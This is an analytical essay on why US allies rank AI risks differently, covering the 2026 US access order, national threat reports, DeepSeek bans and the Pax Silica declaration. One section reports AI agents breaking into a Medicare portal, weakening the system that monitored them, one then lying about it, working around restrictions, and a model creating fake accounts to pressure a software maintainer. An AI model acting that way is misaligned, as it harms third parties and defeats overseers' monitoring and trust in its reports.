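Foreign politicians quickly took the June order as a warning about depending on American technology, rather than about jailbreaks. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said that the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization" if Europe did not build its own models. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, called for sovereign AI and complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't learn from the episode and diversify. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports all four reactions.

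Carney described dependence as a risk that a country creates through its own choices, which let him take it seriously without accusing Washington of hostility. Grudler presented the order as proof of what Liberals and Democrats had warned about since Trump took office, and Groothuis said it showed "once again" that Europe needed its own models. As Jervis would have expected, the order strengthened the beliefs people already held.

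In one respect, the June order comes close to what Snyder called abandonment. It denied allied organisations a tool for finding flaws, and it was still in force when the Five Eyes agencies told them to strengthen their defences urgently. But American organisations also lost the tool at first, which makes the order look more like a clumsy precaution than a betrayal. The comparison fits better from 26 June, when Washington gave Mythos 5 back to selected Americans first, and in September, when it put American systems ahead of British tests.

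His theory also helps explain why governments complained so little. An ally that fears abandonment has a reason to show loyalty. Before the lunch with technology executives at Évian, The National predicted that European leaders would avoid the feud between Trump and Anthropic and lobby to become trusted partners. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. In September the British government publicly stressed how closely it worked with Washington, while some of its officials told the Financial Times they feared protectionism. A joint assessment based on what allies say in public would probably understate their concern about dependence.

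Still, British ministers didn't defer to Washington on everything. During the dispute over AISI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used a trip to the United Nations to call for a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### Can a restriction persuade allies?

Allies could also read the order as stronger evidence of danger than a warning alone. To prevent misuse of a model, the United States interrupted a leading American company's business and cut off its own citizens' access, even though its president had opposed heavy regulation of AI. An ally that doubted earlier warnings might reasonably conclude that American officials had seen something alarming and that it should act quickly too.

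Some later events support this reading. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so it was not simply punishing Anthropic. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

But the signal was hard to interpret. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke". If officials were acting partly out of a quarrel with Anthropic, the harm they were willing to do to it is weaker evidence that they feared the model. And the official who defended the September request cited the companies' ownership as well as the need to secure American systems.

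Secrecy weakened the signal further. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, links control of access to "securitisation", which means recasting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers. Restricting a model may convince an ally that Washington is serious, but it also prevents the ally from checking whether Washington is right.

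Restricting allies' access might also achieve little. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping models from British testers does little to prevent theft from the companies themselves, which should worry Washington most. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months of June, so any advantage from delay would be temporary.

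### What the allies did next

Allied governments responded to the June order by asking for access to Fable 5, rather than restricting similar models themselves or asking Washington to keep the ban. This suggests they did not take the order mainly as proof that the model was too dangerous. They may still have accepted the warning, since a government that fears hackers has a good reason to want the best tool for finding security flaws in its own systems. They largely agreed with Washington about the danger of hacking but disagreed about who should have that tool.

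The restriction probably drew attention to the subject. AI executives joined the G7 leaders for lunch days after the order, and The Next Web suggested that Washington's changes of policy had prompted the Five Eyes warning. But much of the advice in that warning dated from April, before the order, and the G7 leaders' paragraph on frontier AI was vague. The order may have sped up discussion without bringing governments closer to a common view.

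Spending is a better test of whether allies came to see dependence as a danger, but they had already announced much of the money they cited. In the Lords debate, four days after the order, the minister cited £1.6 billion for British AI, made up of £500 million for investment in companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan that the government had already announced. The European Commission had also announced its plans for "gigafactories" and other large computing facilities by the end of the Évian summit. These programmes show that governments were worried about dependence before June, but not how much the order changed their minds.

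The clearer reactions were smaller or came from companies. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the loss of access to Anthropic's models when it announced plans to replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, said firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open models from outside the United States. The German defence company Helsing and the French AI company Mistral were working together on defence AI, which The Next Web described as Europe hedging.

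Britain hesitated to go further. In the same debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed training a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to raise his proposal with her department. She defined sovereignty more as making technologies other countries cannot do without, such as new AI chips, than as owning models. A partner that needs British chips would find it harder to cut off Britain's access to its models, but this leverage will take years to build. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, a rough indication of the scale of the competition.

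In October, Britain reportedly recovered its early access by lobbying. The heads of its intelligence agencies were reportedly warning ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI, a danger that also preoccupied Washington. Narayan was preparing a speech arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and Burnham planned to seek common safety standards through the G20 the following year. Trump, by contrast, had presided in Washington as AI companies signed an accord to regulate themselves. With access restored, the two governments were again arguing mainly about how to respond to the threat.

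## Why do allies rank the same AI risks differently?

Most allied governments publish accounts of the dangers they face, so outsiders can compare how they view AI. In the latest accounts, from 2025 and 2026, officials mostly describe AI as worsening older threats such as espionage. They differ more about which country to worry about and whether AI systems could themselves get out of control.

### What six governments have published

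In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies gave AI a much larger part in their annual threat report than in 2024 or 2025. They treated it as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists, rather than as a separate threat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the report to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that humans had to stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

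British officials have put AI on three different lists. The best known, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. In July officials added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water and police systems. Defence Online (2026) reported that AI was making such attacks more sophisticated and more common. Officials rated a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026).

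The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a July 2025 document about slower-moving challenges, has an entry on AI. The entry covers crime, disinformation, biased decisions, lost jobs and safety measures that lag behind the technology, but not loss of control. According to Westminster Brief, a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the National Risk Register would include loss of control, and the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department's separate AI risk register already covered it.

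In its assessment for 2025 and 2026, Canada's cybersecurity agency judged that AI was making it easier to take up malicious hacking. Its parent agency had earlier thought it very likely that Russia and China would remain responsible for most AI-assisted hacking and disinformation that analysts could trace to a state, according to NDTV Profit's *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattack, May Shut Down Public-Facing Websites Temporarily*.

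Germany's federal domestic intelligence report, the *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, presented on 30 June 2026, describes right-wing extremism as the greatest threat to the constitutional order. Some German states were more explicit about AI. Rhineland-Palatinate's own *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* says that AI could speed up radicalisation, make propaganda cheaper and, in extreme cases, help to plan attacks. The interior ministry of neighbouring North Rhine-Westphalia gave AI a separate chapter for the first time in its *Verfassungsschutzbericht des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen 2025*.

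Estonia comes closest to treating an AI product as a threat in itself. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's report for 2026 has a section, *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, that is entirely about the Chinese model DeepSeek. In Australia, Mike Burgess, head of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, predicted in February 2025 that foreign intelligence services would exploit AI over the next five years (The Star, *Foreign spies seeking AUKUS secrets, Australia intelligence chief says*, 2025).

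| Country | Role of AI | Actor named | AI systems out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amplifier of every main threat | China, as the leading competitor | One sentence in Gabbard's statement |
| Britain | Amplifier of cyberattacks, and a chronic risk of its own | None in the entry on AI | On a separate departmental list |
| Canada | Amplifier of hacking | Russia and China | In the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents |
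| Germany | Amplifier of extremism, in two state reports | Extremist groups | Outside the domestic agencies' legal task |
| Estonia | DeepSeek is a threat in itself | China | The DeepSeek section covers censorship and propaganda |
| Australia | Amplifier of espionage | Foreign intelligence services, unnamed | Among the new threats its cyber agency listed in October 2026 |

These governments were answering different questions. Gabbard followed the order of the president's National Security Strategy, so she discussed migration and drug trafficking long before AI. Germany's domestic agencies watch people and groups, which gives them little reason to study an AI system that acts on nobody's behalf. Burgess delivers his assessments as speeches, and The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) pointed out that his audience includes the people who threaten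 Australia.

Much of the evidence also stays secret. Britain's register is the public version of an internal assessment. Dan Rogers, director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (unrelated to the American think tank CSIS), acknowledged in the agency's public report that it often cannot say much in public (CSIS, 2026). The National Interest (2026) praised the American report's analysis of cyber threats but criticized it for hedging on specific hostile operations already under way.

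Details can also change when others repeat them. Gabbard told senators that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from hospitals, governments and religious institutions. Defense One described the operation as run by China, but she didn't name a country in her published statement.

A government that leaves loss of control out of its main public document may still take it seriously. Britain's National Risk Register leaves it out, but in October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, said it would be reckless to ignore the harm that autonomous AI systems might do by evading human control, even if they never "mean" to do any. The House of Lords Library has reproduced his remarks.

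### Geography

Walt's theory implies that states near Russia will worry most about Russia and states near China about China. This prediction holds fairly well for threats in general. The foreword and opening chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's report (2026) are about Russia, while Japan's government called China its greatest strategic challenge in its 2022 security strategy.

In June 2026 Burgess told Australians that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into an infrastructure company's network and prepared to sabotage it. He was particularly worried about one state, which he did not name. His agency struggled to find a country in the region that this state's hackers had not compromised, according to Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure* (2026). In 2025 he had apparently referred to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking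 group.

Countries far from both Russia and China tend to name both as threats. According to Fortune (2026), Anne Keast-Butler, director of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in May 2026 that the two countries were increasing their espionage and that Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead.

Geography is a poorer guide to views about AI. Estonia borders Russia and is thousands of kilometres from China, but its intelligence service's section on AI is about a Chinese product. Russia has no chatbot nearly as popular abroad, so capability probably mattered more than distance. Estonians also worry about Russian uses of AI. The Government Office of Estonia's *Hostile special services* describes how, after Estonia restricted Kremlin-controlled channels, Russian influence operations moved to social media and increasingly used deepfakes.

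Distance may not prevent allies from working together. Participants at a 2025 workshop on military technology raised the familiar transatlantic split over whether China or Russia should take priority. But according to Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker's summary of one group's discussion, NATO members mostly agree on which technologies are important, and the harder problem is putting shared goals into practice in countries with very different resources.

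### History

The Estonian service based its questions to DeepSeek closely on Estonia's own history. It asked about 1991, when the country regained its independence from the Soviet Union, and about the Bronze Night of 2007, when riots over the removal of a Soviet war memorial preceded a wave of cyberattacks. DeepSeek answered those questions fairly neutrally, but its answers became more evasive as the questions approached the present.

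When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80 per cent of the answer consisted of Chinese talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. DeepSeek described the international reaction to the killings in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had occupied, but would not answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. It also avoided questions about a Chinese ambassador who claimed in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law, a subject that an intelligence officer in Portugal might not have thought to raise.

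The service concluded that China was using DeepSeek to spread a distorted view of the world. Its examples support the narrower claim that DeepSeek censors subjects that matter to Estonia. But the service did not publish how many questions it asked or name the Western systems it used for comparison. It also treated DeepSeek's use of "we" as proof that the answers came straight from Chinese officials, although a model trained on many official statements might write "we" without copying any of them.

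American testers found a similar bias with a more systematic method. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. So although Estonian history influenced what the service looked for, that isn't a reason to dismiss the bias it found.

A country's history doesn't fully explain how it ranks risks. Slovakia lived under communism and Soviet occupation, yet its government no longer regards Russia as a threat. And since 2018 the whole EU has had largely the same data protection law, including countries without the history often used to explain Germany's strict privacy laws, its experience of the Gestapo and the Stasi secret police.

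Recent events seem to have a clearer effect, as Jervis would have expected. Defence Online reported that British officials added "digital resilience failure" to their register after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in July 2024. In the same revision they removed the threat of disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain had reduced its dependence on them. Australia's cyber agency listed unintended actions by AI agents as a new threat within weeks of learning that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website.

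Canada may be the next ally to rank AI-enabled cyberattacks higher. On 30 November 2026 its government announced that over several weeks it had detected intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI tools. The defence department had to take down a recruitment website, and the foreign ministry temporarily lost a portal for trade permits. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the attackers had compromised "some data" and that such threats would only increase, according to CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026).

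Canadian officials had not publicly blamed any country. Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) reported that the European Commission had also disclosed an AI-assisted attack in November, from the month before. If direct experience matters as much as Jervis thought, AI should feature more prominently in the next Canadian assessment than in those of allies that have not suffered such attacks.

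### Trade

Chipmaking equipment is the best test of whether trade explains how governments see the threat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make many of the other tools. The Netherlands and Japan both sold a great deal of equipment to China. If trade determined how governments saw the threat, we would expect both countries to have resisted export controls.

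On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow, since Chinese factories could otherwise have replaced some American tools with theirs. Both governments announced controls within six months:

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 March 2023 | 31 March 2023 |
| In force | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
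| Covered | Some advanced lithography machines and related tools | 23 kinds of equipment |
| Stated ground | Preventing military use, avoiding strategic dependence, keeping the Dutch technological lead | Preventing military use |
| Country named as the target | None | None |

The Dutch had withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, also after American pressure. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the new rules were not aimed at any particular country, but China was the main market they affected.

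Trade did not stop the Dutch and Japanese governments from acting, but their decisions don't prove that their leaders shared Washington's view of the danger. Both countries depended on American protection, and because ASML's machines contained American parts, Washington could have imposed its own rules if the Dutch had refused. Under Snyder's theory, allies who thought the threat was exaggerated would have made the same decisions.

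Trade had more influence on how far the controls went. The controls left many older machines unrestricted, and Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of them, partly to stockpile them before the rules tightened. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older models, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment.

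In May 2026, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service listed China and India among the main perpetrators of espionage and foreign interference, even though Prime Minister Carney was seeking closer economic ties with both (Lévesque, 2026, *India, China among main perpetrators of foreign interference, new CSIS report says*). Trade seems to affect what a government does about a threat more than whether its intelligence agency reports it.

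### Exposure

The United States has little reason to fear that an ally will cut off its access to frontier models. In her statement, Gabbard discussed rivals that might attack the United States or overtake it, but did not mention the danger of relying on another country's AI.

Countries that mainly use other countries' models risk losing access to them. In June 2026 the Canadian government was using Mythos 5 to test its critical systems when Washington barred foreigners from the model, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue 'call to action'*. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a policy institute, described reliance on American cloud services, computing power and AI as a major strategic consideration for Europeans. It also noted that NATO mainly wants its members' systems to work together, while the EU, whose membership largely overlaps with NATO's, puts more emphasis on controlling critical technologies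 itself.

Britain is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind, which makes frontier models, has its headquarters there but belongs to an American company. The British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a separate entry on the dominance of global technology companies, and notes that two companies controlled 70 to 90 per cent of the country's cloud computing market. It also warns that a few dominant companies could threaten to relocate unless governments met their demands for low taxes and less regulation. But it describes the danger as coming from companies and does not consider what might happen if the American government gave those companies an order, as that government did 11 months after the analysis was published.

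Exposure explains worries about dependence better than geography, history or trade does. It is less useful for explaining worries about loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its operators could harm a country whether or not that country had built it. Of the governments in the first table, those of the United States, Britain and Australia have given loss of control the most official attention. The United States and Britain test frontier models themselves, and Australia had experienced the OpenAI break-in. The common factor seems to be direct evidence of how AI systems behave rather than having more to lose. This is only a suggestion, because there are few countries to compare.

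### One Chinese model, many responses

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly became one of the most popular in the world. Allied governments had to decide what to do about the same product at almost the same time, so their decisions make an unusually good comparison.

| Country | Date | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 January 2025 | The Navy told its members not to use it; other agencies issued separate bans | Security and ethical concerns |
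| Britain | Late January 2025 | No ban | The technology secretary said people should make their own choices |
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority blocked it nationally | Inadequate answers about the use of personal data |
| Japan | Early February 2025 | Ministers advised officials to avoid it | Doubts about data protection |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Banned from all federal government systems and devices | An "unacceptable level of security risk" |
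| Canada | 6 February 2025 | Barred from government mobile devices | Improper collection and retention of sensitive data |
| Netherlands | February 2025 | Civil servants barred from using the app | Risk of espionage |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads suspended nationally until 28 April | Breaches of privacy law |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Unlawful transfer of data to China |
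| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Banned in public administration | The Chinese state could obtain users' data |

None of the four explanations predicts this pattern well. Italy is far from China but acted more strictly than nearby Japan. South Korea, which is even closer, suspended new downloads for only ten weeks. The Czech ban fits a history of Soviet domination, but Australia imposed a similar ban without that history. Australia also sells about a third of its exports to China, more than almost any other ally. Its ban applied only to official systems, so it cost exporters nothing directly, although Beijing could have retaliated.

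Reliance on foreign models doesn't neatly explain the countries' different responses either. The United States has the strongest competing products and could most easily do without DeepSeek, but it had no single ban for the whole federal government in early 2025. Canada and the Netherlands depended much more on foreign models and quickly barred the app from official use.

A better predictor of how far restrictions went is which official body made the decision. Italy, South Korea and Germany were the countries where restrictions went beyond government staff or officials tried to extend them. In all three, a data protection authority with powers covering private users took the lead. Where security officials or ministers responsible for the civil service led, they usually protected official devices. Both kinds of official could have held the same view of China and still produced different restrictions.

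Italy's case also supports this explanation. The same Italian authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, an American product, in March 2023, also over personal data, and the Italian government had not reached a new judgement about Chinese AI. The authority's decision on DeepSeek may therefore reflect how strictly it enforces privacy law more than how Italians see China.

The governments were also reacting mostly to the app, which sends data to servers in China. DeepSeek published the model, R1, for anyone to download, and a company that runs it on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to China. Microsoft began offering the model on its cloud service within days. The Estonian service's warning that every question helps to train Chinese AI applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service, but not to those who run a private copy. The Estonian service's complaints about censorship could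 apply to both groups, since some of the bias is in the model.

The bans are good evidence that many allies distrusted Chinese companies with their data. But none of the stated reasons in the table concerned a cyberattack by the model, help with biological weapons or loss of control, so the bans are poor evidence of what these governments thought about advanced AI.

### Public opinion and changes of government

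Voters in allied countries disagree about AI at least as much as their governments do. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. About half of Americans, Italians and Australians said it did, as did 45 per cent of Canadians and 39 per cent of Britons, compared with 28 per cent of people in Japan and 16 per cent in South Korea.

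These opinions don't match the official decisions. South Koreans were the least worried, but their privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek. Americans were among the most worried, but their government spent 2025 removing rules on AI and rejected the Paris declaration. The survey question is also a weak measure of how citizens see a security threat, because it asked about daily life and people may have been thinking about jobs or schools rather than hackers.

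Pew also found that, across the 25 countries it surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Governments in many of these countries would therefore meet some public resistance if they had to justify following Washington's judgement on AI, even where people trust China less.

Party politics explains little about how allies responded to DeepSeek. South Korea's regulator suspended downloads of the app and later allowed them again under the same conservative administration. Australia's Labor government banned the app from official systems, just as an earlier conservative government had excluded Huawei from 5G networks. Canada's centre-left Liberal government restricted DeepSeek on official phones, but Britain's Labour government, also centre-left, imposed no ban.

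Changes of government have a much greater effect on which harms officials discuss. At the 2024 US threat hearing, intelligence leaders repeatedly warned about AI and disinformation. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns over Ukraine, and a State Department official said generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources. In 2026, Defense One found no meaningful mention of either subject in that year's report or hearing.

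The US administration had changed, but the danger from AI-made disinformation remained. Defense One reported that AI-made falsehoods had spread across social media around the world, often with support from Russia and China. Republicans had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, and the Trump administration had closed a State Department office that dealt with foreign disinformation.

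America's allies continued to treat interference in democratic politics as a threat. The day before the 2026 hearing, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare" to a new level, including in democratic politics. Four months later, Britain added interference in its democratic process to the National Risk Register.

The change of president is the most likely reason for the omission. America's location and history did not change between 2024 and 2026, and its trade and exposure did not change nearly enough to explain it. Public opinion didn't cause it either, at least if general concern about AI is a fair guide. In 2025 Pew found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were worried about AI in daily life.

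Priorities can also shift without an election. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a stronger focus on crime and national security. This came days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. The change may have reflected American influence, though British ministers had their own reasons to stress security.

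The American view of China has been steadier. In 2024, under President Biden, the intelligence agencies warned that AI could help develop new materials that would make China's military more competitive. In 2025, under President Trump, they described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, and a year later they called China the most capable competitor. An ally that wanted American agreement to outlast the next election would have had a better chance with a sentence about China than with one about disinformation.

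## Is the common threat a rival or AI itself?

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology behind AI. It did not mention China, although most observers took China to be its subject. Leaders of more than 20 countries had warned at the United Nations two months earlier that AI could develop faster than people's ability to control it, but the declaration did not mention this danger either.

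A government that mainly fears a rival wants its allies to guard chips, factories and models, and to help it stay ahead. One that mainly fears AI itself wants tests before release, prompt reports of accidents and perhaps slower development. It also needs the rival to adopt the same measures, because a system that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai could do as much harm as one from San Francisco.

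### The San Francisco Declaration

The declaration came out of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded the group on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 members by August.

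The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Thirteen days earlier, Washington had cut off foreigners' access to two leading American models. Brussels was already preparing to join when the order came, Euronews (2026) reported. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in response.

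On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Of the other nine, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have mutual defence treaties with the United States, and only Britain is a NATO member.

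The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. A technology counts as sensitive if AI supply chains need it and its theft or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". The definition also covers technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on.

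Under the main part of the definition, officials can't tell whether a technology is sensitive until they know who is hostile. The signatories did not list any hostile actors, and they may have different ones in mind. South Korea worries about North Korea, and India about Pakistan as well as China. Israel and Qatar both signed, 14 months after Israel carried out an air strike in Qatar's capital.

Most observers took the text to be about China. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) described it as written with China in mind. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that the signatories would draw up a joint list of technologies that needed more protection from Chinese influence. The text also uses phrases that Western governments often apply to China, such as "economic coercion" and "non-market policies".

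Leaving out the name made it easier for countries that trade heavily with China to sign, and President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping four days later. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said that it did not mean to isolate any one country, according to VOA (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning nevertheless responded to the declaration by criticising exclusive groupings.

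The signatories want to protect AI more than they want protection from it. Their definition of sensitive technologies refers to "misuse", which implies a user, so it doesn't easily fit a system that acts against its operators' wishes. Their definition of infrastructure fits better because it covers "disruption" whatever the cause. An AI agent could disrupt a port without anyone telling it to, though the signatories did not mention that possibility.

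They did not even agree on what to call the technology. Washington uses "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, refers to artificial intelligence for some participants.

The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

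The group on security and resilience could take up accidents if its members wanted to. At the retreat where they signed the declaration, officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The declaration is not binding, so it's too early to know whether the groups will deliver anything.

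Mint also reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. There was no sign by early December that they had, and on 1 December SBS News' *헬버그 미 국무차관 "'팍스 실리카'는 미래 결정할 자유 위한 것"* still described the declaration as the work of ten countries. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU countries had complained before the signing about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate. France had been one of the most vocal sceptics of Pax Silica since the summer. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, approvingly repeated a French description of Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

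### The price of treating China as the threat

The declaration required very little of its signatories, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cost some allies a great deal. It would press them to copy American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they refused, Washington could impose restrictions itself. Congress was folding the bill into its annual defence legislation in early December, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The bill would limit Chinese purchases of some older ASML machines and their servicing.

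Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill. Fakti.bg's *EU opposes US over chip exports*, which relays a Politico report, says the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, shared American concerns about access to advanced technology but wanted allies to negotiate any restrictions. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the subject with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

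As in the dispute over Soviet gas, the Europeans accept that the other side is dangerous but object to losing the trade. A newer complaint is directed at both the United States, Europe's main protector, and China, the main US rival. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen said in Paris on 3 December that Washington and Beijing had both restricted access to advanced technology over the previous year.

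### AI agents on other people's websites

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the Australian government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

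Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June. A few days later the company described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

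In July the British government's AI Security Institute had an accident while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access and was running without its cyber safeguards. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

These cases meet only part of the definition of loss of control. The systems acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, but those people could apparently stop them once they noticed. But noticing can take a long time, as it did with Medicare. The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish, so the cluster in May and June may partly reflect better searching.

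Still, officials no longer needed laboratory experiments to imagine the problem. The incidents, along with warnings from company insiders, helped make AI a major topic at the UN General Assembly in September, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

### Why allies have no procedure for this

After a serious cyberattack, allied intelligence services compare evidence, work out who did it and may jointly blame the attacker. Almost every step goes differently if the intruder is an AI agent from an ally's company:

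| Step | A hostile state's hackers | An AI agent from an ally's company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | The victim or a friendly intelligence service detects the break-in | The company may be the first to know |
| Collecting evidence | Several governments compare what they have | The company holds most of the records |
| Judging intent | Analysts study the attacker's aims | Possibly nobody intended it |
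| Responding | Public blame, sanctions, in extreme cases collective defence | Questions to the company, perhaps new rules for it |
| Political cost | Falls mainly on a rival | Falls on an ally's industry |

Australia's defence treaty with the United States requires the two countries to consult when either sees a threat to its security in the Pacific. They could use that clause to discuss an AI accident, but its drafters in 1951 were thinking of armed attack by an outsider. Invoking it over Medicare would have meant asking Washington for help against an American company. Dealing with the company directly and writing rules at home was much simpler.

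The United States, as the allies' protector, is in an awkward position too. Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry over fears he considered unjustified, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. An ally that complained loudly about an accident caused by an American AI company would therefore be challenging US policy as well as the company.

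If the person maintaining the software project in the British test had lived in France, the French government could have complained to Britain about a government laboratory and to the United States about an American model. It isn't obvious which government should have investigated.

Governments dealt with a similar gap after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 by agreeing on a convention that requires countries to notify others that an accident might affect. No equivalent treaty exists for AI.

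### Burnham, Trump and the governments between them

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The Korea Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted binding safety measures for advanced AI, but that neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea.

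Trump answered in his speech to the General Assembly the next day. He rejected international control as a "globalist scheme" and compared people who warned about AI to those who had warned about global warming. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. The danger he described was losing to China, and a day earlier he had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media.

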